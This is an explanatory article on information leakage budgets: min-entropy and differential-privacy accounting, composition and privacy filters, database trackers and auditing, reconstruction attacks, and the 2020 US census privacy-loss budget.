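# Information budgets: limiting what repeated queries can reveal

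## What a leakage budget counts

An information budget, or leakage budget, is a limit on how much anyone may learn about a secret by asking questions that bear on it. Many systems hold sensitive information but still have to answer such questions. Examples include a statistics office with a file of incomes, a messaging service that looks up phone numbers, a language model, and a software agent with access to a user's files. Computer scientists call such a system an oracle. The querier is the person, program or AI agent that asks the questions. A series of answers can reveal the secret even if each answer is harmless alone. The oracle therefore counts each answer against a total, keeps a running record called the ledger, and stops answering when the total is used up.

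If a secret is one of 1,024 equally likely values, numbered 0 to 1,023, a querier can identify it with ten questions to an oracle that truthfully answers yes or no. Asking whether the value is below 512 leaves 512 candidates, whatever the answer. The next question cuts them to 256, and the tenth leaves one. The questions don't have to depend on earlier answers. Each value can be written as ten binary digits, so ten fixed questions, one per digit, also identify the secret. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) proves in general that a fixed list of questions can extract as much as an adaptive strategy, though the adaptive strategy may need far fewer questions.

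The simplest defence is a rate limit, which caps the number of queries in a period, whatever the answers reveal. At five questions a day, the ten-question search takes two days. A querier with two accounts can still finish in one day by using each account to ask for five of the ten digits. The limit slows down a single account, but the number of questions is a poor measure of what the querier has learned. Asking "is it below 512?" twice counts as two queries, although a truthful repeat reveals nothing new. If the oracle accepts "what are the last five digits?", that counts as one query, although the answer reveals half the digits.

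A leakage budget for the same oracle might permanently limit all queriers together to four yes-or-no answers about the value. Four answers can form 2⁴ = 16 different patterns. For each pattern the querier has one best guess, so at most 16 of the 1,024 values can lead to a correct guess, a chance of at most about 1.6%. A thousand accounts do no better than one, because they share the same four answers. The drawback is that an honest user who asks the fifth question gets no answer.

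### Prior and posterior belief

Before asking anything, the querier has a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the secret. The answers update this to a posterior belief. Leakage is how much better the querier can infer the secret from the posterior than from the prior, so it depends on the querier's prior as well as on the answers.

This matters when the querier has auxiliary information, meaning anything it knows about the secret from elsewhere. Suppose it has already worked out that the value is one of 16. Its chance of guessing correctly starts at 1 in 16, and four well-chosen answers then reveal the value. This sixteenfold increase is within the budget, because a budget of this kind limits only the factor by which the chance can rise. The final chance also depends on the starting chance.

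Researchers measure leakage in three main ways, and the choice affects what a budget promises.

### Min-entropy leakage

Min-entropy leakage is about a querier who gets one guess. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) gives the standard formula. Write p(x) for the prior probability of value x and P(y | x) for the probability of answer y when the value is x. Then

V(before) = the largest p(x)

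V(after) = the sum, over all answers y, of the largest p(x) · P(y | x)

min-entropy leakage = log₂ [ V(after) / V(before) ]

V(before) is the chance that the best guess is right before any answer, and V(after) is that chance after the answer, averaged over the possible answers. Each bit of leakage doubles the chance. In the running example, any yes-or-no question whose answer is not known beforehand raises it from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024, which is one bit. Even "is it 417?" leaks one bit. The answer is almost certainly no, but a yes reveals the whole secret, and the average is again 2 in 1,024.

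The promise is therefore an average over answers. A budget of four bits does not stop a lucky querier from asking about 417 and hearing yes. The definition also does not cover a querier who wants only part of the secret or can try several guesses, but two results help here. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) describes maximal leakage, a stricter measure based on the largest rise in the chance of guessing any function of the secret, such as whether it is even. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes the miracle theorem, which applies to every "gain function", or way of scoring how useful a guess is to an adversary. Under any of them, leakage is at most the largest min-entropy leakage that the oracle can produce under any prior. For instance, if the querier gets three guesses instead of one, four answers raise the chance of success from 3 in 1,024 to at most 48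 in 1,024, still a factor of 16.

Auxiliary information can also be false or out of date. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone proposed a metric based on min-entropy that accounts for an adversary's possibly mistaken beliefs, such as those people pick up from social networks and online forums.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the older measure, and it comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Uncertainty about the secret X is its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely values. Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty once the querier has seen the answers Y:

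I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

A question that splits the candidates in half has a mutual information of one bit. "Is it 417?" has only about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always no, which reveals little. The figure is even smaller for larger secrets. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits for a single check of a random 64-bit password.

Averaging can be badly misleading, even though the figure it gives for a failed password attempt seems sensible. Compare two oracles for the 1,024 values. The "jackpot" oracle returns the entire value when it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise returns "no". The "two-digit" oracle always returns the last two binary digits. Mutual information is about 1.4 bits for the jackpot oracle and 2 bits for the two-digit oracle, so a budget measured in mutual information would treat the jackpot oracle as safer. Yet a querier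 guesses the value correctly 12.6% of the time with the jackpot oracle, against 0.4% with the two-digit oracle. Min-entropy leakage is 7 bits for the jackpot oracle and 2 bits for the two-digit oracle.

The pair is a scaled-down version of two programs by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, analyzes them for a secret of 8k bits. The program that sometimes reveals the whole secret leaks 8k − 3 bits of min-entropy and the one that always reveals a fixed portion leaks k + 1, although mutual information gives them about the same leakage. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* attributes this problem to the purpose for which Shannon designed mutual information. An average is a suitable measure for a communication channel that people use many times, but much less suitable for an adversary who sees only one or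 a few outputs.

### Privacy loss

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the data of one person. The oracle adds random noise to its answers, and the guarantee compares two databases, x and x′, that differ in that person's entry only. As Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, given x) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given x′) + δ

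and the same with x and x′ exchanged. The parameter ε is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε protects more. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases in which the loss is worse than ε; with δ = 0 the guarantee is called pure.

In the running example, suppose the value from 0 to 1,023 is one person's entry. A truthful yes-or-no answer then has no finite ε, because an answer that is certain under one value is impossible under another. The oracle must therefore sometimes answer falsely. Under randomised response, it gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which at ε = 0.1 is 52.5%, barely better than chance. Either answer then shifts the odds between any two values by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105.

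Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on average leakage because it covers every answer, including unlucky ones, and holds for any prior belief and any auxiliary information. It limits the difference that one person's entry can make. A querier can still learn something about a whole group from the database and draw a conclusion about a member without violating differential privacy.

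The three measures have no fixed conversion rate. For example, a hundred randomised answers at ε = 0.1 carry at most about 0.18 bits of mutual information in total, but under the usual rule for adding up privacy loss, they add up to ε = 10.

### Composition

Composition is the rule for how the leakage from single answers adds up over a series. The rule is simple for truthful yes-or-no answers, because each adds at most one bit of min-entropy leakage, so k answers leak at most k bits.

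A ledger that measures each release in isolation can undercount leakage. Suppose the oracle draws a random number, gives it to one account, and gives another account the secret plus that random number (starting again from 0 after 1,023). Neither account learns anything about the secret alone, but together they can recover all 10 bits of it. *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) warns that two releases can reveal far more, in mutual information, than the sum of their separate contributions. The remedy is to measure each new answer jointly with everything already released.

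The basic rule for pure differential privacy is to add up the ε values of the individual answers, provided each answer stays within its own ε whatever the earlier answers were. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) traces this rule to the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, although that paper gave it only for one type of noise.

Addition assumes that every answer does its worst and that all of them point the same way. With random noise this is very unlikely. One answer points towards the truth and the next points away from it, so the losses partly cancel, and the spread of the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. The advanced composition theorem of 2010 makes use of this. For k answers, each with pure privacy loss ε, it gives

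total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε √(2k ln(1/δ′))

where δ′ is an allowance, chosen by whoever sets the budget, for the chance that the losses fail to cancel. Take 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶. The first term is 1.05 and the second 5.26, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 10. A later form of the theorem, which Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) give in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, shrinks the first term and brings the total to about 5.8.

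These differences can determine whether a budget guarantees anything. With 1,024 possible values, a total of ε limits the chance of a correct guess to about e^ε in 1,024. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, which is more than 1,024, so the budget sets no limit. At 6.3 the limit is about 54%, and at 5.8 about 31%. The oracle gave the same hundred answers each time and the querier learned the same amount, but a better proof gave a tighter bound. A ledger of this kind records an upper bound on leakage, and a loose bound makes the oracle stop earlier than it has to.

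The 2010 formula does not always give a smaller total than plain addition. At ε = 0.1, it gives about 1.8 for ten answers, while addition gives 1, and its total becomes the smaller one only at about 35 answers. The saving also depends on the allowance δ′, since *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) points to mechanisms for which no total below the plain sum is valid unless δ increases. That paper also derives the exact optimum for repeated answers with the same parameters. When the parameters differ, computing the exact optimum is intractable, but *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* explains that good approximations are quick to compute.

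### Odometers and filters

Rogers and colleagues noted that people generally overlooked a condition of all these theorems. The querier may choose each question in light of earlier answers, but someone must fix the number of answers and the ε of each before the first question. Real analysts decide as they go. If they find a result too noisy, they use more of the budget to get a more precise one, and if they see what they wanted, they stop.

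Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. An odometer gives an upper bound on the privacy loss so far after each answer, and with high probability all of these bounds hold at once. A filter stops the answers before the loss exceeds a preset total. Before each answer, the oracle submits the proposed ε to the filter and answers only if the filter allows it.

Both can be built by adding up the values of ε that the analyst actually used, but not by putting those values into the advanced composition theorem afterwards. That theorem treats the accumulated loss as a random walk and bounds how far the walk is likely to have moved after a number of steps fixed in advance. A querier who watches the answers can stop when the walk has moved unusually far, and the bound is not reliable at a moment chosen this way.

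A filter avoids the difficulty because its total is set in advance. Rogers and colleagues proved that filters can match advanced composition up to constant factors. An odometer has no preset total, and its running bound must hold at every moment simultaneously. They proved that in some cases this makes the bound looser by an unavoidable extra factor. The factor is small, at most about √(log log n) for their own odometer on a dataset of n records.

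The constants in the 2016 filters were too large for practical use. Whitehouse and colleagues removed most of that cost by keeping track of the sum of the squares of the ε values instead of the number of answers. Their filter lets the querier continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½ Σε²

stays within the preset total. For 100 answers at 0.1 this again comes to about 5.8, so the freedom to choose ε along the way is now practically free. The two tools still differ in what they deliver. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) makes the point that a filter gives a differential privacy guarantee in advance, whereas an odometer gives a reading at the end that is harder to interpret.

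A single number such as ε only crudely summarizes how much an answer might reveal. Modern accounting methods keep the whole probability distribution of the loss, but this more exact accounting has turned out to be harder. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that a filter that adds up these distributions and halts when the result exceeds the budget does not, in general, guarantee that the loss stays within the budget. The guarantee holds for every possible budget only if, for any two combinations of permitted queries, one is at least as revealing as the other in every respect. Hardly any realistic set of queries meets that condition. Filters that track a single parameter, such as pure ε or the parameter of Gaussian noise, avoid the problem. For the common (ε, δ) budget, the true guarantee is worse than the intended one by a factor that grows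 only slowly with the number of rounds and the strictness of the parameters. Approximations carry a separate risk. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) reports that a filter based on a bell-curve approximation underestimates the loss at realistic settings when each query uses a random sample of the records.

A ledger can track leakage using only the rules set before the first question, or also the noise mechanism chosen for each answer, or also the answers themselves. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026), Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon prove that each additional kind of information can improve performance without bound. They construct a process in which most answers happen to cause no privacy loss and an occasional one causes some. A filter that uses the answers can continue until the first actual loss, while a filter that uses only the mechanisms must stop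 early in case the loss has already happened. But when the decision to stop depends on the answers, stopping can itself reveal information, and some natural-looking rules of this kind break the privacy guarantee.

### Budget scopes

A budget's scope determines which answers count toward the same total. So far, we have assumed that someone has already chosen it. The table shows the usual choices for the 1,024 values, with four truthful yes-or-no answers per budget.

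| Scope | Answers that share one total | What happens to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Account | All answers to one account | Three accounts that pool their answers find the value |
| Subject | All answers about one person, whoever asks | The cap of 16 in 1,024 holds, unless another person's record gives the value away |
| Data source | All answers from one database | The cap holds for that database; a second database with a copy has four answers of its own |
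| Device | All answers that one phone or browser gives | The cap holds for that device; the owner's other devices have separate budgets |
| Period | All answers in one day or month, after which the total starts afresh | The value is out in the third period |

A budget that resets each month is a rate limit measured in bits. It makes sense for a secret that changes, such as someone's current location, but much less for a fixed one, such as a date of birth.

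Cryptographers have gone furthest in tying the budget to the secret. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* describes the bounded-leakage model, in which an attacker may ask an oracle any questions about a secret key, choosing each after seeing the last answer. The only limit is on the total number of bits the oracle returns over its lifetime. The designer must build a cipher that remains secure after that many bits have leaked. This approach relies on knowing which answers concern the secret, which is easier for a key than for a medical history because a key is far better defined.

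Scopes can also overlap. Account budgets fail when queriers pool their answers (collusion) or when one party runs many accounts (Sybil accounts). A single shared budget withstands both, but the first querier can use it up. Taylor and colleagues set two limits on every release, one on what the recipient learns from it and a looser one on what all recipients so far would know if they pooled everything. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) keeps separate limits for each analyst, each view of the data and the whole database. How far apart to set the individual and pooled limits depends on how likely collusion is, which the administrator has to estimate because none of the three measures includes it.

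## Statistical databases: differencing, audits and refusals

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as their total pay, while keeping each person's record secret. The simplest protection is to release a total only if it covers at least k people, since a total over one person is just that person's record. The database also needs an upper limit, because a querier could otherwise find one person's record by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone. With n records, it therefore answers only for groups of between k and n − k people.

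### The tracker

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that this rule almost never protects anyone. Their example is an invented college with 12 employees, where Dodd is the only female computer science professor. With k = 2, the database answers for groups of 2 to 10, so it refuses to give the total pay of female computer science professors. The querier asks for the total pay of all women, which is $90,000, and then for the total pay of all women except computer science professors, which is $75,000. These groups have five and four members, so the database answers both questions, and the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's pay.

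The second question uses what Jan Schlorer called a tracker. Like the random number in the earlier example of two accounts that pool their answers, the pay of the other four women hides the secret only until someone subtracts it.

This kind of tracker needs a new formula for each victim. Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, a single group that works against everyone in the database. Any group of between 2k and n − 2k people will do, and in the example the seven men qualify. The querier asks for three things:

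- the pay of the men and the pay of the women, which add up to $194,000 for the whole college
- the pay of everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor, $119,000
- the pay of everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor, $90,000

Together, the last two totals include Dodd twice and everyone else once. They add up to $209,000, which is $15,000 more than the total for the whole college.

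Raising k doesn't help much. With k = 4, the database answers queries only about groups of four to eight. The table also lists political contributions, and the four mathematicians gave $900 in total. The mathematicians and Dodd together gave $950, so Dodd gave $50. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker can exist for k up to a quarter of the records, and that a pair of trackers can work for k up to a third. When k is a third of the records, the size limit already blocks most of the questions an honest user might ask.

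Trackers are also easy to find. Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knew ten characteristics of a patient could find a tracker for that patient within 1,024 queries. Guessing is usually enough to find a general tracker.

Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot maintain complete secrecy and also give exact statistics for any group a user chooses. It must either refuse some queries, using a better criterion than group size, or give inexact answers, and researchers have tried both approaches.

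### Auditing the history

A size limit applies to each question separately, without considering earlier answers. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, criticized the access controls of the time for a similar reason, since they kept no history of the information already given out. Query auditing adds that history. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes an auditor that checks whether the answer to a new question, combined with all the earlier answers, would reveal something forbidden. The querier then gets either the answer or a denial.

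For totals, the check is ordinary algebra. Each total is an equation whose unknowns are the individual salaries:

Cook + Dodd + Flynn + Irons + Knapp = $90,000

Cook + Flynn + Irons + Knapp = $75,000

The auditor answers the first question and refuses the second, because the two equations together can be solved for Dodd's salary. The same check stops the general tracker, which is also a set of equations with a solution. The ledger here is the list of equations, and the limit is that they must not reveal anyone's salary.

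An auditor that checks only for exact values can still allow answers that reveal information about individuals. The college has two computer science students, Irons and Lord, who earn $6,000 between them. The auditor will release that total, although it shows that neither earns more than $6,000. If Irons asks for the total, she can subtract her own $3,000 and learn what Lord earns. The auditor cannot detect this unless it has information about who is asking and what they already know.

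The auditor must also keep one history for all queriers to withstand collusion, so earlier questions can prevent later ones from being answered. Once anyone has asked for the total pay of women, nobody can ever get the total for women outside the computer science faculty.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor can work offline, checking a finished list of questions and answers for breaches, or online, deciding whether to answer each question as it arrives. Using the offline check online can leak information. If the auditor looks up the true answer, adds it to the history and refuses when the check fails, the refusal depends on the true answer, so the querier can learn from the refusal.

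Suppose the querier knows that the largest of three salaries a, b and c is $90,000, and asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is $90,000, the auditor can safely give it, because c could still be anything up to $90,000. If the answer is less, c must be $90,000, so the auditor refuses to answer to protect c. But a querier who knows the auditor's rule can tell that it leads to a refusal only in this case, so the refusal also reveals that c is $90,000.

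In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a repair in which the auditor decides whether to refuse without looking at the true answer to the new question. It uses only what the querier already has, namely the past questions, the past answers and the new question. It refuses if any data consistent with that history would lead to a breach. The querier could predict the refusal by running the same procedure, and so learns nothing from it. In the example, the auditor always refuses to give the larger of a and b, because c might be the largest. It therefore refuses even when a or b is the largest and the true answer would have done no harm. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that questions about maximums can be audited this way.

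Totals of unrestricted numbers avoid the problem. Whether a set of totals reveals Dodd's salary depends on who is in each group, not on the amounts, so the auditor can decide without looking at the amounts. This is no longer true when the values have known limits. If each person's entry is 0 or 1, a total of 0 over five people reveals all five entries, while a total of 2 reveals none for certain. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* presents a later scheme that prevents leaks through denials when queriers mix sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

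### How much noise is enough

The other option is to answer every question inexactly. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, by Denning and Schlorer, describes adding noise to the data as one way to protect individuals. It is difficult to know how much noise to add.

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim answered this for a simple database that holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. The querier can name any group, and the database returns the number of people in that group whose bit is 1, with an error of at most E.

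Suppose first that the querier can ask about every possible group. It then searches for any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. Such a list can be wrong about at most 4E people. The people whom the list wrongly marks 1 form a group whose true count is zero and whose count according to the list is the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the database's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument limits the people wrongly marked 0 to 2E. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the querier gets at least 960 of them right.

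Asking about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups that can be formed from 1,000 people is impossible, but Dinur and Nissim's main result is that a querier can reconstruct nearly the whole database with a practical number of questions and amount of computing if the error is well below the order of √n. The √n threshold comes from how wrong lists behave on random groups. If a list is wrong about a fixed share of the people, its mistakes in the two directions partly cancel in a randomly chosen group, and its count typically misses the true one by an amount of order √n. Much smaller noise cannot hide this mismatch, so a moderate number of random groups is enough to rule out every badly wrong list.

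For 10,000 people, √n is 100. An error of that size is 1% of the population, so it hardly affects a national average, but it makes the answer to a question about 50 patients in one clinic worthless. Dinur and Nissim also showed that the threshold is about right by giving examples in which noise only slightly above √n preserves privacy.

An auditor that looks for exact disclosure would never detect this attack, because no equation in the history is exact. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* traces the definition of differential privacy directly to this discovery. It also quotes the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery from Dwork and Roth's textbook, which states that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." Differential privacy quantifies the accuracy of each answer through the privacy loss ε, and composition accounts for the number of answers.

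### Belief thresholds

Differential privacy works well for large groups. It works badly when the secret is a single person's record and the querier needs a usable answer about that person, because the noise needed to hide one record then drowns the answer. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, therefore returned to exact answers and refusals, but with a finer test than the auditor's. Their oracle is a program that holds one user's data and answers questions from advertisers and apps. For each querier it keeps a probability for every possible value of the secret, as its estimate of what that querier believes. The user sets a threshold t, and the oracle answers a question only if

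P(s | o) ≤ t for every possible answer o and every value s of the secret.

If it answers, it updates the estimate. If it refuses, the estimate stays as it was.

In their example, Bob's birthday is September 27, which is day 270 with days numbered from 0 to 364. He doesn't want any advertiser to have more than a 20% chance of guessing it. An advertiser at first considers all 365 days equally likely and asks every day whether Bob's birthday falls in the next week. The table continues the example past the two questions that Mardziel and colleagues work through.

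| Question | Days left after "yes" | Highest chance of a correct guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 260 to 266? | 7 | 14% | Answered: "no" |
| Days 261 to 267? | 1 | 100% | Refused |
| Days 262 to 268? | 2 | 50% | Refused |
| Days 263 to 269? | 3 | 33% | Refused |
| Days 264 to 270? | 4 | 25% | Refused |
| Days 265 to 271? | 5 | 20% | Answered: "yes" |

The first "no" removes days 260 to 266, so a "yes" to the second question would leave only day 267. Bob's true answer, "no", would be harmless, but the oracle still has to refuse. If it refused only for people born on day 267, the advertiser could infer their birthday from the refusal. Simulatable auditing uses the same fix, and Mardziel (2015), in *Modeling, Quantifying, and Limiting Adversary Knowledge*, credits Kenthapadi and colleagues with addressing the problem in a similar setting.

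After the final "yes", only days 267 to 271 remain, which puts the advertiser exactly at the threshold. The oracle then refuses any question that could narrow those five days further.

The leakage budgets described earlier limit the factor by which the chance of a correct guess can rise, while Bob's threshold limits the final chance. For an advertiser that starts at 1 in 365, the threshold is equivalent to a budget of about 6.2 bits, a 73-fold increase. For one that starts at 1 in 10, it allows only a doubling. The threshold also applies to every possible answer, whereas min-entropy leakage is an average over answers. It therefore forbids a question such as "is it day 270?", because a lucky guess would reveal the day.

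That strictness blocks a birthday-greeting app, one of the uses Mardziel and colleagues have in mind, because the app needs the answer to exactly this question. To use the app, Bob has to lift the threshold on the day itself and protect a combination instead. His policy in the example already includes a separate limit of 5% on day and year together. The combination is often the sensitive part. Mardziel and colleagues cite an estimate that zip code, birth date and gender together identify 63% of Americans.

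### Wrong priors, collusion and computing cost

The guarantee depends on the oracle's estimate of what the querier believed at the start. Suppose an advertiser knows from a photo of Bob's party that his birthday falls in days 270 to 276. The "yes" to the last question in the table then leaves only days 270 and 271, so the advertiser has a 50% chance of guessing the birthday, while the oracle's model puts that chance at 20%. The refusals are still harmless because they depend only on the model and the past answers, but the answers reveal more than the oracle estimates.

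Mardziel suggests taking starting beliefs from census data or other public statistics. He also suggests keeping several such beliefs and answering only if all of them stay below the threshold. This protects Bob only against the beliefs he thought to include, and each added belief leads to more refusals. Differential privacy needs no such list, which is its main advantage here. Mardziel's analysis assumes that the querier learns about the secret only through the answers, so it does not cover what the querier could infer from how long the oracle takes to reply.

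Keeping a separate estimate for each querier fails if the queriers share answers. Suppose one advertiser first asks whether Bob's birthday is in days 263 to 269, and another first asks whether it is in days 264 to 270. Each question is safe to answer for a querier that has asked nothing before. But if the answers are "no" and "yes", together they leave only day 270.

The obvious remedy is to keep a single estimate for all queriers, as if they shared every answer. Mardziel points out that this makes the system less useful and can also underestimate what one querier believes. When answers are partly random, a later answer can lower the pooled confidence in a value, while a querier that never saw that answer remains confident. He therefore proposes keeping both a pooled estimate and a separate one for each querier, and refusing a query if either fails the threshold check. With a pooled estimate,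 a refusal to one advertiser may reveal something about what another has been told. But the refusal can't take anyone past the threshold as long as the pooled estimate is right, because that estimate is already calculated as if everyone knew all the answers.

The third weakness is the amount of computation required. The oracle has to work out every possible answer to a question and how each would change the probability of every possible value of the secret. Sampling methods are slow when there are many values, and with too few samples they can underestimate what the querier knows. Mardziel and colleagues instead describe beliefs as a limited number of geometric regions, with upper and lower bounds on the probability in each. This approximation can overestimate what the querier knows but never underestimate it. With one region allowed, their program estimated that an advertiser could be certain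 of Bob's birth day and year after the birthday question, so it would have refused to answer. With two regions, it found the correct probability, 1 in 259.

On a 2011 desktop computer, the researchers' program took about 3 seconds on the birthday question, while the sampling program used for comparison took about 17. When the range of birth years was widened to a century, the first program's time barely changed and the sampling program ran out of memory. Harder questions took much longer. One based on a pizza advertisement took between two and a half and six and a half minutes at most settings, and over 100 minutes at one. Nearly all the time went on counting the possible values inside each region, which becomes extremely slow as the shapes get more complicated. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but they would still grow with the complexity of the shapes. *Dynamic Enforcement of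 Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2013), by the same researchers, uses simpler shapes, which reduces the computation with little or no loss of precision.

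## The 2020 US census and Apple telemetry: budgets divided by subject

The US Census Bureau and Apple have both used differential privacy with budgets divided by subject. For the 2020 census, the Bureau held everyone's true answers and added noise to the tables it published. It split one total budget among tables about persons, housing and places. Apple adds noise on each user's device, so the company never receives the true value. It gives each kind of data, such as emoji or web domains, its own daily budget.

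### Setting the census total

Federal law requires the Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, but it doesn't specify a value of ε. The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, whose members at the time were all senior career executives, chose the value, according to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*.

The committee started with a low limit. For a 2018 rehearsal it chose ε = 0.25, and the Census Bureau (2019) warned that the resulting data might be too inaccurate for anything except testing. From October 2019 the Bureau published demonstration data, made by running the new system on the 2010 census, so users could compare the noisy figures with those published a decade earlier. The first four releases used ε = 4.0 for data about persons. The Bureau kept this value fixed to see the effect of changes to the algorithm, but its report *The Road Ahead* acknowledges that some users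 came to expect just as much noise in the final data.

After more than 600 test runs, the Bureau raised the budget to 10.3 for persons and 1.9 for housing (Census Bureau, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). Users who tested the data released with this budget in April 2021 still complained that figures for tribal areas had become less accurate and that errors differed systematically between large and small places and between racially mixed and homogeneous ones. In June the committee settled on 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing, a total of 19.61. It rejected requests for nearly perfect counts in every census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes data, because the Bureau considered such counts incompatible with any working protection (Census Bureau, 2021).

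That total covers only the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts. The Census Bureau gave some additional budget to a later file with more detail on age, family relationships and housing, so the total privacy loss for one person is higher than 19.61. The Bureau reported that the settings fixed for redistricting limited how far it could improve some of the later figures, such as the ages of people in nursing homes and other group quarters.

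### Dividing the census budget

The Bureau did its accounting in another parameter, ρ, which suits bell-shaped noise and simply adds up across tables. The final values were 2.56 for persons and 0.07 for housing. A standard formula converts ρ to ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The Bureau converted ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ with a slightly tighter formula than the standard one. It converted the values for persons and housing separately and then added the results, which overstates the total. Adding the two values of ρ first gives an ε of about 18.2, even with the standard formula.

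Each person appears in the counts for the nation, a state, a county, a tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people), a block group and a block, so the Bureau had to divide the budget among these levels. It didn't have to divide the county share among counties, because each person lives in only one. The Bureau allocated 2.5% of the persons budget to the national level, 35.1% to states, 10.9% to counties, 16.8% to tracts, 30.6% to block groups and 4.0% to blocks.

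Within each level, the Bureau divided the budget again among tables of total population, race, Hispanic origin, voting age and combinations of these. The Bureau published state populations without noise, but it still gave states a large share of the budget. It used most of that share to separate the residents of tribal areas from the rest of each state's population. That split took about 32% of the entire persons budget, up from about 10% in the April release.

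County population totals show what a larger share buys. All the errors in the table come from runs on 2010 data.

| Settings | ρ for all person tables | Share for county totals | ρ for county totals | Average error per county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 demonstration | 1.05 | 2.5% | 0.027 | About 5 people |
| Final settings | 2.56 | 8.3% | 0.213 | 1.75 people |
| Later experiment with 10% more budget | 2.81 | 8.3% | 0.234 | 1.71 people |

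For these totals the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√ρ, so the average error should be about 0.8/√ρ. That predicts errors of 4.9, 1.7 and 1.7 people, close to what the Bureau measured. County totals had eight times as much budget under the final settings as under the April settings, and the error fell by a factor of about √8, or 2.8. Halving the remaining error would take four times the budget.

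The formula overestimates the error for blocks. The direct count of each block's population received about 0.005% of the persons budget, which implies noise with a standard deviation of about 89 people, more than many blocks contain. The average error was only 4.85. The Bureau's TopDown Algorithm works from the nation downwards and adjusts the noisy figures so that they are non-negative whole numbers that add up to the figure for the larger area. This removes much of the noise but adds a bias. A true count of zero can only go up, and since the total is fixed, the extra people must come from the larger groups. The users who tested the April data had noticed biases of this general kind.

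A particular fact can become better protected even as the total budget grows. Between April and June 2021 the persons budget rose from 10.3 to 17.14, but the share for blocks fell from 51% to 4%. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021) confirms that the increase went mainly to block groups and larger areas. If a querier knows everything about a person, including their block group, except which block they live in, only the block-level tables can help identify the block. By the standard formula, the ε for those tables fell from about 7.5 to about 3.2. Leaving δ aside, the largest factor by which they could shift the querier's odds therefore fell from nearly 1,900 to about 24.

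Even the totals are only upper bounds on the privacy loss. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (2024) calculates that the Bureau added more noise than its stated budget required. With a more exact analysis, the Bureau could have reduced the noise variance in the national figures by 20.88% under the same budget, making errors about 11% smaller.

### The reconstruction dispute

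The Bureau adopted differential privacy after attacking its own 2010 census. It had protected people in that census mainly by swapping some records between places, and had published more than 150 billion statistics. Each statistic gives an equation about the people in some area, like the salary totals in the earlier college example. The Bureau's researchers solved these equations for the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of all 308.7 million people. About 46% of the reconstructed records matched a real one exactly, and 71% matched if the age could be off by a year. The researchers then linked the records to commercial files containing names and addresses, and confirmed that they had correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

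Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, and David Van Riper replied in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that these figures had no baseline. The Bureau had reported how often a querier would be right after seeing the tables, but not how much of that accuracy was leakage from the tables. Many blocks have so many residents that a randomly chosen age and sex will often fit someone who lives there. In their simulation this happened 52.6% of the time. When they also assigned everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% of the made-up records matched on all characteristics, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

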